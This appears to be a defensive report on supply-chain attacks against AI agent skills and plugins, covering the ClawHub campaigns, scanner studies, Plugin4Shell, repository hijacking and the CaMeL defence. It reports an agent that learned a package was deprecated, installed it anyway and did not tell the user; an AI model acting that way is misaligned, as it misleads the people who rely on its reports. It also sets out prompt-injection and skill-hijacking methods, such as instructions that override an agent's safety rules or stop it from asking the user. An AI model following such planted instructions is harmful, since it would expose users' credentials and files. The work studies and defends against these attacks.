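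Other researchers confirmed the main findings. The Hacker News reports that the group OpenSourceMalware described the same campaign, and Trend Micro separately found ClawHub skills that installed Atomic Stealer. Koi does not report how many people installed the skills. By 16 February it had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the total had fallen to just under 8%.

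### The skills that ClawHub's checks missed

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, first added a way for users to report skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill with more than three reports. ClawHub then added automated checks by VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus programs, and ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026.

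| Skill | What it did |
|---|---|
| Two assistants for TradingView, a service for traders | Led to a web page with a command that installed a macOS password stealer |
| omnicogg | Installed Atomic Stealer |
| money-radar | Recommended financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission |
| letssendit | Had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token |

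The two TradingView skills reused the ClawHavoc method with a new server and different malware. ClawHub passed one and had reached no verdict on the other. A check for known malicious files could easily miss the new malware, but the fake prerequisite was the same trick Koi had found in over 300 skills.

omnicogg hid its attack from scanners by making a file too large. The harmful command came at the start, followed by 22 MB of filler, and many scanners skip files of that size. The security company JFrog had already exposed this skill in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May.

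The other two skills made money without installing malware. Before answering a financial question, money-radar fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's server, and it instructed the agent to always use the links in that list. The publisher could therefore change the agent's advice at any time without updating the skill. This weakens a point Noma makes in favour of skills, that they resist later changes because they are usually static files.

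With letssendit, the operator could buy the new token at its lowest price before the agents received any. Outsiders might then mistake the agents' purchases for real demand and push the price up, letting the operator sell at a profit. Unit 42 calls this fraud but gives no figure for losses. The user's files and passwords might be safe with either skill, so a scanner that looks only for theft or malware would have little to detect.

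OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the publishers' accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its five cases show that the checks had gaps but cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Its report also lists Koi's product among Palo Alto Networks' products, so the two companies' findings should not count as independent.

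### From 98,380 skills to 157

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues searched two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which catalogue skills from public GitHub projects without reviewing them. They narrowed the collection in three stages.

| Stage | Skills | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Showed a warning sign when run | 762 | 0.77% |
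| Confirmed as malicious | 157 | 0.16% |

In the first stage, software searched scripts for 14 patterns, such as reading stored passwords or sending data to an outside address, and GPT-5.2 looked for manipulative instructions. The researchers then ran each suspicious skill several times in a container stocked with fake credentials. Warning signs included attempts to send out those credentials or to contact a server that the documentation did not mention. Two reviewers examined the 762 skills that showed such signs and counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed. Most of the 605 they did not confirm were legitimate tools that handle sensitive material, such as password managers and security testing programs.

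The figure of 157 is a lower bound. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer to act could escape detection. To estimate how many malicious skills they had missed, the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed. About 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. If that share holds for the rest, the true total is closer to 235, or 0.24% of the collection.

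Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that did not fire during the test. Liu and colleagues do not show that these triggers were harmful. If all of them were, the malicious share would be about 4%. The researchers also did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). These 85 skills each imitated a different brand, in fields from finance to healthcare, and all shared 26 identical lines. The shared lines included a promise that the skill never transmitted the user's credentials, although the skill installed code from an outside server.

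Liu and colleagues distinguish two main types of attack:

- **Data Thieves** (110 skills) fetch and run outside code, often to collect credentials and send them away.
- **Agent Hijackers** (16 skills) use written instructions to override the agent's safety rules or its duty to consult the user. One posed as a tool for making AI more truthful. Another, for the messaging service Slack, forbade the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions.

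Eight skills combined both methods, and the other 23 used neither. The researchers take the small overlap as evidence of two separate strategies. But at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves came from the publisher of the 85 imitations, so the split partly reflects one publisher's template. Still, software that watches for downloaded code would miss most Agent Hijackers.

Some skills would have fooled a careful reader too. One was a copy of a legitimate 484-line PowerPoint skill with three added lines, which instructed the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to a stranger.

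The registries removed or delisted all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. These registries catalogue files stored on GitHub, so delisting a skill does not necessarily delete the original. It also does not remove copies that people have already installed.

### Why 12%, 0.16% and 26.1% can all be right

A month before that collection, a study of the same two registries with the same first author had reported a far higher figure. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of 31,132 skills.

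The 26.1% figure covers deliberate attacks, careless programming and features that could be dangerous if misused, which the study's software could not reliably tell apart. A skill could be counted for installing a package without pinning its version, or for requesting more file access than it needed. The share was 67.4% among skills for security testing, partly because such tools are meant to do risky things. The 26.1% is therefore the share of skills that a person should review, and it does not measure how many developers intended harm.

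Among skills that people had labelled by hand, 86.7% of those the software flagged were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of all the vulnerable ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, the false alarms and missed cases would roughly cancel out, and about 27% of the skills would be vulnerable.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* describes 5.2% of skills as having patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent. This looks too strong, because the later study confirmed malice in only 0.16% of skills from the same registries. The later figure may be too low, but it was at least based on what the skills did when they ran.

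| Study | Where and when | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Malicious skills, checked by a researcher | 11.9% |
| Liu and colleagues (98,380 skills) | Two other registries, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour seen in a test run and confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | The same two registries, December 2025 | Any risky pattern, whatever its cause | 26.1% |

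Koi's rate is high mainly because a large campaign hit a small registry. The 335 ClawHavoc skills made up nearly 12% of ClawHub's 2,857 skills, but would have been only 0.5% of the 67,453 skills that a later study collected there. One determined publisher can change the percentage of malicious skills within days.

A count by Snyk, another security company, is harder to reconcile with Koi's. Its *Technical Report* (2026) describes 76 confirmed malicious skills in a February copy of ClawHub's catalogue, or about 1.9% of the 3,984 skills analysed there and on a second marketplace. Snyk counted only skills it called "highly malicious", and its copy may have included fewer of the ClawHavoc uploads. At the high end, Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42.

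Snyk also found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, a much broader category than confirmed malicious skills. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* explains that less severe warnings, such as one for a skill that fetches third-party content, indicate exposure to attack and do not show that the skill is malicious.

The chance that a user will install a malicious skill depends on which skills people download, so none of these percentages measures it. A few popular skills may account for most installations.

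### How many of a scanner's alarms are right

Malicious skills are rare in a large registry, so even an accurate scanner will raise mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical registry of 100,000 skills, 160 of them malicious (close to the rate Liu and colleagues confirmed), a scanner that catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 144 malicious skills and about 998 harmless ones.

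- It correctly flags 90% of 160, which is 144.
- It wrongly flags 1% of 99,840, which is about 998.
- It raises about 1,142 alarms in total, of which 12.6% are right.

In general, if *b* is the share of skills that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is:

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

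This share is the scanner's *precision*. It depends heavily on *b*, so the same scanner would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set in which half the skills were malicious. Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their method on a set of 300 skills, half of them malicious. That result alone doesn't establish the method's precision on a whole registry, which is why their manual review of the 762 skills is so important.

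For at least half of its flags to be correct in this example, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of harmless skills. A registry could also combine two scanners. The table assumes that both have the accuracy described above and make mistakes independently.

| Rule for an alarm | Alarms | Share that are right | Malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner flags the skill | 1,142 | 12.6% | 16 |
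| Both scanners flag it | 140 | 93% | 30 |
| Either scanner flags it | 2,145 | 7% | 2 |

Requiring both scanners to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more attacks. This works only if the scanners can detect the same attacks.

### How ClawHub's scanners disagree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared three scanners on the 67,453 skills that had a ClawHub verdict on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal looks for known malware in a skill's files. ClawHub's static analysis searches text and code for dangerous patterns, such as exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model and other methods to assess what a skill's instructions and declared abilities would let an agent do.

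ClawScan combines these results with information about the publisher and the skill's history, and a language model then gives the verdict. It rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. The table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills in each group.

| Scanner | All skills | Clean | Suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.8% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
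| Static analysis | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 52.8% of the skills. In 81.9% of those cases, the other two scanners did not flag the skill, and all three flagged only 468 skills. No pair of scanners scored above 0.082 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

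Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they examine different things. Antivirus programs detect malware in a skill's files, while SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much freedom. This explanation fits most of the table, but it doesn't account for SkillSpector flagging clean skills almost five times as often as malicious ones. The study counts a missing result as no alarm, so some of the recorded non-alarms may be missing results.

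Neither simple way of combining the three scanners would work for ClawHub. Blocking only the skills that all three flagged would stop at most 14 of the 206 malicious ones, because SkillSpector flagged no more than 14 of them. If ClawHub instead blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would lose more than half its catalogue and still miss 50 malicious skills, which ClawScan had identified from other evidence, such as their origin.

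The verdicts may be wrong, since the study used ClawScan's automated decisions and released no human labels to check them. The authors acknowledge this and present the study as a measure of disagreement, not of accuracy or of how common malicious skills are. Another limitation is that they work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

Three examples show why a single label can mislead. ClawScan rated a skill for saving meeting notes clean because it openly stated how it used the user's login, but SkillSpector gave the same skill the highest risk score of 100. ClawScan rated a remote control for Roku televisions suspicious because it did not fully disclose ways for others to send it commands, even though a known OpenClaw developer had published it. A browser skill was classed as malicious because it promoted ways around websites' checks for bots, though it might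 harm websites more than the person who installs it.

The researchers recommend combining several kinds of scan with test runs and human review of disputed cases. Test runs give the best evidence of what a skill does, but they are expensive for a registry of this size. Liu and colleagues found that a 60-second run can miss an attack.

### Ox Security's count across four ecosystems

In November 2026 the security company Ox Security published *Plug and Pray*, a report on 542,207 open-source components it analysed between July and October. They came from npm, PyPI (the main registry for Python packages), MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills that Ox flagged. Suspicious code ran during installation or loading in 16% of the flagged MCP servers and none of the flagged skills.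 Ox also reports that 44%, apparently of flagged skills, contained instructions to send data out.

These percentages are shares of components that already looked suspicious, so they do not mean that a quarter of all skills contain an injection. They suggest that a scanner designed for npm packages, where attackers often run code during installation, would miss many of the problems in skills.

Ox also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, but Infosecurity Magazine does not say 82% of what. The preceding sentences concern MCP servers, so the figure most likely refers to the malicious servers among them, though it could cover malicious components from all four ecosystems. It cannot sensibly mean 82% of all MCP servers.

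If the figure does describe malicious MCP servers, comparing a new version with an older one would catch only a minority of them, because most had no clean version on record. Pinning could have protected users of postmark-mcp, but it would not help anyone who pinned a malicious first version. "First observed" may not mean first published, so some of the 82% could have had a clean version before Ox began watching.

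## Plugin4Shell: when the reviewed code is not the code that runs

Pinning works only if the host installs the reviewed version. In September 2026 the security company AIR reported that the major coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI never checked this, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell. The flaw undermined the main protection against plugins that become malicious after a review, and even a working pin does not cover all changes.

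### What a pin is meant to guarantee

A marketplace for coding agents often lists the address of a plugin's repository instead of storing the plugin itself. The plugin's author manages the repository with *git*, a program that keeps every saved version of a project's files. Git identifies each version, or *commit*, by a hash, a string of 40 digits and letters that it calculates from the files and their history. If the author changes a single character, the new commit has a different hash.

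A reviewer reads one commit, and the marketplace records its hash as the pin. The host should then install only that commit, whatever the author later adds to the repository. Security companies call this *SHA pinning*, after the family of algorithms that produces the hashes.

A pin also delays bug fixes, because users keep the faulty version until the marketplace pins a newer commit. Claude Code and Codex then install the new version in the background by default. In principle, these updates only move users from one reviewed version to the next.

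### The missing check

The attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot exploits the way git looks up names. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, a news report for The Next Web, explains that a git *branch* can have almost any name, including one that looks exactly like a commit's hash. A branch is a label that points to a commit, and the repository's owner can move it to a different commit at any time. The attack runs in this order:

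1. A marketplace reviews a harmless commit and pins its hash.
2. The attacker, who controls the plugin's repository, creates a branch with that hash as its name. The branch points to hostile code, and the attacker makes it the repository's default.
3. The host downloads the repository and requests the pinned hash.
4. Git finds both a commit and a branch with this name and chooses the branch.
5. The host installs the hostile code and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

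The host makes a correct request but accepts the result without checking it, so the attacker does not have to break the hash algorithm or create two commits with the same hash. In a variant of this problem, Gemini CLI fetches the right commit, but a default branch with a particular name can take over the next step and keep the reviewed code from reaching the disk.

The missing check fits in one line:

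```
If the hash of the installed commit differs from the pinned hash, stop.
```

None of these steps involves the language model, so training it to resist prompt injection would not prevent the attack. Users would also have little reason to suspect anything, since they had chosen a reviewed plugin from a marketplace they trusted.

Automatic updates extend the attack to people who installed the plugin long before. AIR calls it "zero-click" because the victim does not have to do anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (RCE is remote code execution, running a program on someone else's machine) quotes AIR's explanation that the swap reaches existing installations when the marketplace moves its pin to a newer commit. The attacker still needs the marketplace to accept an update, so that the pin moves, but a harmless update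 is enough. Anyone who installs the plugin after the swap gets the hostile code immediately.

*Plugin4Shell*, AIR's own report on the flaw, calls it the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That claim is hard to accept because the PluginLab flaw, which Salt Security published in 2024, had already exposed the users of dozens of ChatGPT plugins through one faulty toolkit. AIR also says that the flaw lies in the distribution layer beneath the agents, yet says in the same list that only a change to the agents' own software can fully fix it. Plugin4Shell stands out because the makers of four competing products all left out the same check.

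### Who was exposed, and who fixed it

An attacker must control the plugin's repository, either as its original author or by taking it over. For the branch attack, the hosting service must also allow branch names that look like hashes. According to AIR, Bitbucket and any self-hosted git server allow such names.

IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply that it blocks branches and tags that imitate commit hashes. AIR answered that Copilot also supports repositories stored elsewhere. Both statements are correct, but GitHub's reply matters more than AIR's headline of "millions of agents affected" suggests, because so many plugins are on GitHub, where the branch attack fails even if the host lacks the check.

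A marketplace could use this protection by accepting only plugins from GitHub. AIR objects that this rule would exclude services that the agents officially support and would not stop the Gemini CLI variant.

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told the four companies in June and published its report on 17 September. Their responses differed:

| Product | Response by 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
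| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the program and will not fix it |

Gemini CLI users remain exposed, and Google advises them to move to Antigravity, its newer agent. Help Net Security says Antigravity was built without the pinning system that the attack relies on. That removes this bypass, but an agent without pins needs another way to stop a plugin from changing after review.

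AIR built working demonstrations against all four agents. Help Net Security mentions no attack on real users, and AIR's figure of millions counts agents that had the flaw, not agents that were attacked. AIR says customers of its marketplace and filter were not affected, and its report also advertises both. But outsiders can check the version numbers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's fixes, and GitHub disputes only how far the attack reaches.

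### A page that changed after the review

In June 2026 AIR had shown that an attacker could change what a reviewed skill did without editing it. Its researchers Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which had the agent ask users about their brand and then build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. They said the preparation took less than an hour.

AIR then made the skill look trustworthy. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company submitted it to a GitHub repository of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects to show approval. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, and it inherited the collection's stars. AIR also paid for an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who were less likely than programmers to inspect a skill file.

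The file contained no hostile code. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the attack through the public record on GitHub and found four instructions that worked together. The agent had to:

- consult an online documentation page for Stitch's software kit
- treat that page as the "ground truth"
- install the kit if it was missing
- handle the installation without bothering the user.

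Hoppe, who writes for the consulting and training firm Agentic.Schule, points out that a conscientious author might write the same instructions for a new and fast-changing tool. The attack depended on the documentation link, which led to a domain that had the product's name in it but belonged to AIR, not to Google.

At first the link led to Google's documentation. All the scanners that AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe because they examined only the files in the package. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

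A pin would not have stopped this, even if the host had made the missing check, because the hash covers the files in the repository, including the text of any link, but not the content a link points to.

| Part of the attack | Would a pin keep it unchanged? |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the skill file | Yes |
| Address of the documentation page | Yes |
| Text of the documentation page | No |
| Script that the page told the agent to run | No |

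The money-radar skill on ClawHub used the same gap by fetching its list of financial products from the publisher's server. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside addresses for this reason.

A reviewer could require authors to copy the documentation into the skill, so that the pin covers it. But the copy would go out of date whenever the tool changed, which is largely why authors link to online pages. A host could instead ask the user before it follows instructions on a web page to install software. Most users in this experiment were not programmers, though, and might well have agreed.

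AIR says it reached more than 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them by the email addresses the script sent back, so only AIR can see the evidence. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026) and The Hacker News both caution that nobody has confirmed the figure and that AIR was about to launch its own marketplace. In its September report, AIR says it "seized control" of these agents. A script that ran on 26,000 machines could have done far more than send an email address, but how much more would depend on each user's permissions and whether the agent ran in a sandbox.

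Outsiders can check the method more easily than the scale. Hoppe read the submission, the review and the skill file on GitHub, and Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier. Help Net Security writes that the plugin spread before it was pulled, but Hoppe still found the file in the collection on 23 September, three months after AIR had revealed what it was.

### Real attacks by delayed change

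Criminals have used a simpler form of the same idea on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs discovered. The attackers copied existing skills and published the copies, which were harmless at first, under similar names. Once the copies had enough downloads to look popular, the attackers added instructions that made agents collect and send out login keys, cloud passwords and database credentials.

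Here the change was in the skill itself, so a working pin to the early version would have kept the hostile instructions out. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but people who had already installed them had to delete their copies themselves.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations. That total includes repeat installations by the same person. Some installations presumably date from when the skills were still harmless, because the attackers waited for downloads before attacking. Zenity could not say how many people lost data. It also found hundreds of empty package names that it believes the attackers had reserved for later use.

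A campaign that AIR reported on 26 November also relied on counterfeits. 自由時報's *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper article, describes how the attackers hid malware in imitations of popular coding skills. The malware stole developers' credentials and used them to infect other software projects. AIR, which calls the campaign TrojanPony, counts 487 affected GitHub repositories. This ability to spread makes the attack more dangerous, because a developer who never installed the counterfeit could still receive the malware through a colleague's project.

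### Skills that change hands

An attacker can also take over a skill that people already use, which avoids having to build a reputation. One method exploits abandoned account names on GitHub. When a developer renames an account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, so a registry that lists the old address still works. But someone else may be able to register the old account name and create a repository with the same name as the original. The redirect then ends, and the registry sends users to the new repository.

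GitHub blocks this for popular projects by permanently retiring a repository's name once its downloads pass a threshold. Less popular projects have no such protection.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, looked for this weakness in 238,180 skills. They registered the abandoned account names and entered the old repository names to see whether GitHub would allow them. They stopped before the last step, which left the existing redirects working. They then kept the account names of the vulnerable projects so that nobody else could use them.

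The researchers found seven repositories, containing 121 skills, that a stranger could have taken over. Most of these skills had few users. Among those on skills.sh, the median was 25 downloads and the maximum was 2,032. The true number of vulnerable skills is probably higher, because they had to register each account by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars.

AIR reports much larger numbers from its own SkillJacking study: 925 hijacked skills, which reached 134,000 agents. Holzbauer and colleagues counted skills that someone could hijack and found no sign that anyone had, while AIR describes its 925 as already hijacked. In its September report, AIR summarizes the study without saying who carried out the takeovers, and no outsider seems to have confirmed either of its numbers.

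The figures could be right, though. They imply about 145 agents per skill, which is within the range of downloads that Holzbauer and colleagues found. One repository can also hold many skills (about 17 on average in their seven repositories), so 925 skills could come from a few dozen takeovers.

AIR argues that its three studies prove a complete attack chain, in which an attacker hijacks a trusted plugin and then uses Plugin4Shell to get past the pin. Each step works separately. But the takeovers that Holzbauer and colleagues describe depend on GitHub's account names, and GitHub blocks the branch names that Plugin4Shell needs for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. For a plugin on GitHub, the combination would therefore work only against Gemini CLI. On other hosts, the attacker would need another way to hijack the plugin, such as a stolen password.

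Besides using pins, a registry can distribute its own copy of each skill. ClawHub does this, so a stranger who claims an old GitHub name gains nothing. Skills.sh fetches each skill from GitHub at installation, as does the command-line program of a third registry, SkillsDirectory. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that both switch to direct distribution. This would also deal with missing skills, since 21,800 of the skills that registries listed were no longer in the repositories the listings pointed to.

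### Servers that nobody maintains

A plugin can become dangerous without any change to its code if researchers find a flaw and nobody is left to fix it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports on a November 2026 study by Glow Labs, a security company's research group. The group read transcripts of real coding sessions and found that agents were installing MCP servers that their maintainers had abandoned.

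In one example, the user asked the agent to set up an MCP server for GitHub without saying which one. The agent installed an old sample server from Anthropic instead of the official one that GitHub maintains. The sample server's repository carries a notice that it will get no more security updates. The package's name apparently came from the model's training data, which dated from when that server was the usual choice.

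Glow Labs attributes 98% of the cases it studied to the model's memory. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. These percentages cover only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server, so they do not show how often agents make this mistake. The article does not give the number of sessions. It reports the same behaviour in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and two other Claude products, and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so a fault in one product is an unlikely explanation.

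The abandoned packages have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025, and five are among npm's 100 most downloaded MCP packages. The total does not separate packages chosen by an agent from those chosen by a person.

Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in the server for Puppeteer, the program that controls a web browser. A prompt injection can make the agent start any program on the user's machine in place of the browser, with commands the attacker chooses. Even if the user approved the server only for browsing, the host applies that permission to the hostile call. Any page the agent opens through the server could carry the injection.

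The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope because they had archived the repository in May 2025. They said they would consider marking the npm package as deprecated, which would display a warning during installation. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use the flaw.

A pin makes this problem worse because it keeps the user on the faulty version. Automatic updates don't help either when no newer version exists. Common security scanners also tend to miss these servers. A developer's host typically downloads and starts them in one step, so they don't appear in the project's list of components, and their flaws aren't listed in the public vulnerability catalogue that scanners use.

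Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, doubts that it would be enough for agents to look up a package before installing it. In one session the agent did so, received the message that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. He sees four groups who could act, each with a drawback:

- Makers of hosts could refuse or flag deprecated servers, but users of any host that did not would remain exposed.
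- Makers of models could retrain them with current package names, which is expensive and would have to be repeated as packages age.
- The owners of the packages could repair the flaws, which is the only remedy that protects people who keep using the old servers.
- Security companies could check each installation through hooks, which many hosts already support. Glow has a commercial interest in this option.

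npm's current rules do not allow the packages to be removed. An owner can withdraw a package only if it has no other owners, no other public package depends on it and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The old GitHub server has six owners and had 185,239 downloads in the week before Cohen spoke to Help Net Security. npm does remove malware, but Cohen found no case of it removing a package for being vulnerable. For now, companies have to search their own MCP settings for the old servers and replace them with the service owner's version where one exists.

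## Separating instructions from data: CaMeL and IsolateGPT

Better training, narrower tokens and working pins make attacks less likely, but an agent will still sometimes read hostile text and act on it. Two research designs limit the harm when that happens. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses which tools to call, and IsolateGPT isolates plugins from one another.

### How CaMeL works

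Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It builds on an idea that Willison published in 2023, of dividing an agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts, which have simpler names here:

- The *planner* is a model that sees the user's request but no emails, web pages or other untrusted text. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out the tool calls.
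- The *reader* is a model that extracts information from untrusted text, such as a client's name from an email. It has no tools.
- The *interpreter* is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the calls. It labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before a tool call, it checks a rule that allows or refuses the call.

The reader's answers go into variables whose contents the planner never receives. Hostile text can therefore change a variable's contents but can't add a step to the program.

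### A false address in the meeting notes

In this invented example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he asked for in the meeting notes. Several people can edit the notes, and an attacker has added a line that gives a false email address for Bob. The planner has not seen the notes and writes a program like this:

```
notes    = open_file("meeting notes")
title    = reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
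address  = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = open_file(title)
send_email(to = address, attachment = document)
```

The reader believes the false line, so by the last step the interpreter holds these values:

| Variable | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The notes, with the attacker's line | Source: a file that other people can edit |
| `title` | "Budget draft" | Source: the notes, through the reader |
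| `address` | The attacker's address | Source: the notes, through the reader |
| `document` | The budget draft | May be read by: the user and Bob's known address |

Suppose the rule for `send_email` is that every recipient must already have permission to read the attachment. The attacker's address is not on the document's list of permitted readers, so the interpreter refuses the call.

Without this rule, separating the two models would not have stopped the attack, because the program ran as the planner wrote it and only the address was wrong. If the attacker's line had told the agent to forward the whole inbox, separation alone would have been enough, since no step in the program forwards the inbox.

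The rule can also block legitimate emails. If Bob had changed his address and the notes gave the new one, the interpreter would block that email too, because it checks permissions, not whether the address is correct. A planner that looked Bob up in the user's contacts would avoid the false address, but it might use an old one. The attacker could also make the reader name the wrong document, and the rule would allow the email if Bob had permission to read that document.

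### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test such designs on the *AgentDojo* benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings and pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting. In one banking case, the user wants to pay a bill and the attacker wants the agent to send money elsewhere.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
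|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The hostile instructions appear in data that the tools return. After each run, fixed code checks the simulated accounts for whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. A language model would be a less reliable judge, since text that deceived the agent might also deceive the judge. A later version of AgentDojo has more workspace attacks and 949 pairs in all, according to *SPA* (2026), so results from different versions are not strictly comparable.

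*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports the CaMeL team's results on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without protection, or about one-twelfth fewer.

CaMeL also uses more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence. None of the other defences the paper compared used more tokens.

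How much usefulness CaMeL loses depends heavily on the rules. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's rule checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. This is consistent with the overall 77%, because only 16 of the 97 tasks involve banking and strict rules are most likely to interfere with payments. But a company whose agent mainly handles payments can expect a larger loss than the one measured across all 97 tasks.

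Progent, a simpler design, may sacrifice less task completion. It checks an agent's tool calls against rules without dividing the work between two models. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task completion without attacks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. During attacks, completion rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because fewer hostile instructions distracted the agent from the user's task.

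Designs that track where data comes from can also reduce the user's work. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), such agents ask for approval only when a call breaks a rule, which should reduce approval fatigue.

### What CaMeL does not guarantee

CaMeL's main guarantee is *control-flow integrity*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a requirement that the agent's tool calls stay within a program based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the program runs, but it can't create a new branch.

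The reader can still give false answers despite this guarantee. If a contract contains a hidden note that misstates its terms, the reader may repeat the false terms in a summary. The user could then make a bad decision even though the agent never called a forbidden tool.

The rules may also be wrong. A rule that lets the agent email anyone at the user's company would not stop an attacker who had taken over an employee's account. CaMeL's rules apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily require an agent to close every security incident it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. If the program breaks a requirement, their software shows the planner how it did so and has it write a corrected version. Because the check has to simplify loops, it may reject some safe programs.

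Even a good rule depends on accurate labels. Garby and colleagues found that a CaMeL program can reveal a secret through a step it skips. For example, if a program changes a variable unless an account balance is high, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL doesn't label that variable as private because the step that would have changed it never ran. The researchers' own design has a machine-checked proof that covers such cases, though attacks still succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs in their banking test.

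Given the attacks described earlier, hostile plugins are a larger gap in CaMeL's protection. CaMeL's planner treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration could influence the program it writes. The interpreter also checks only the values it passes to a tool, so it would have approved a normal email through postmark-mcp, and the package's code would then have added the hidden recipient.

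The guarantee can also fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents using GPT-5.2: a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The attack ran in this order:

1. The database agent returned the records, including the hostile instruction. Its planner never saw them.
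2. The coordinator's reader summarised the records, and the instruction survived in the summary.
3. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent.
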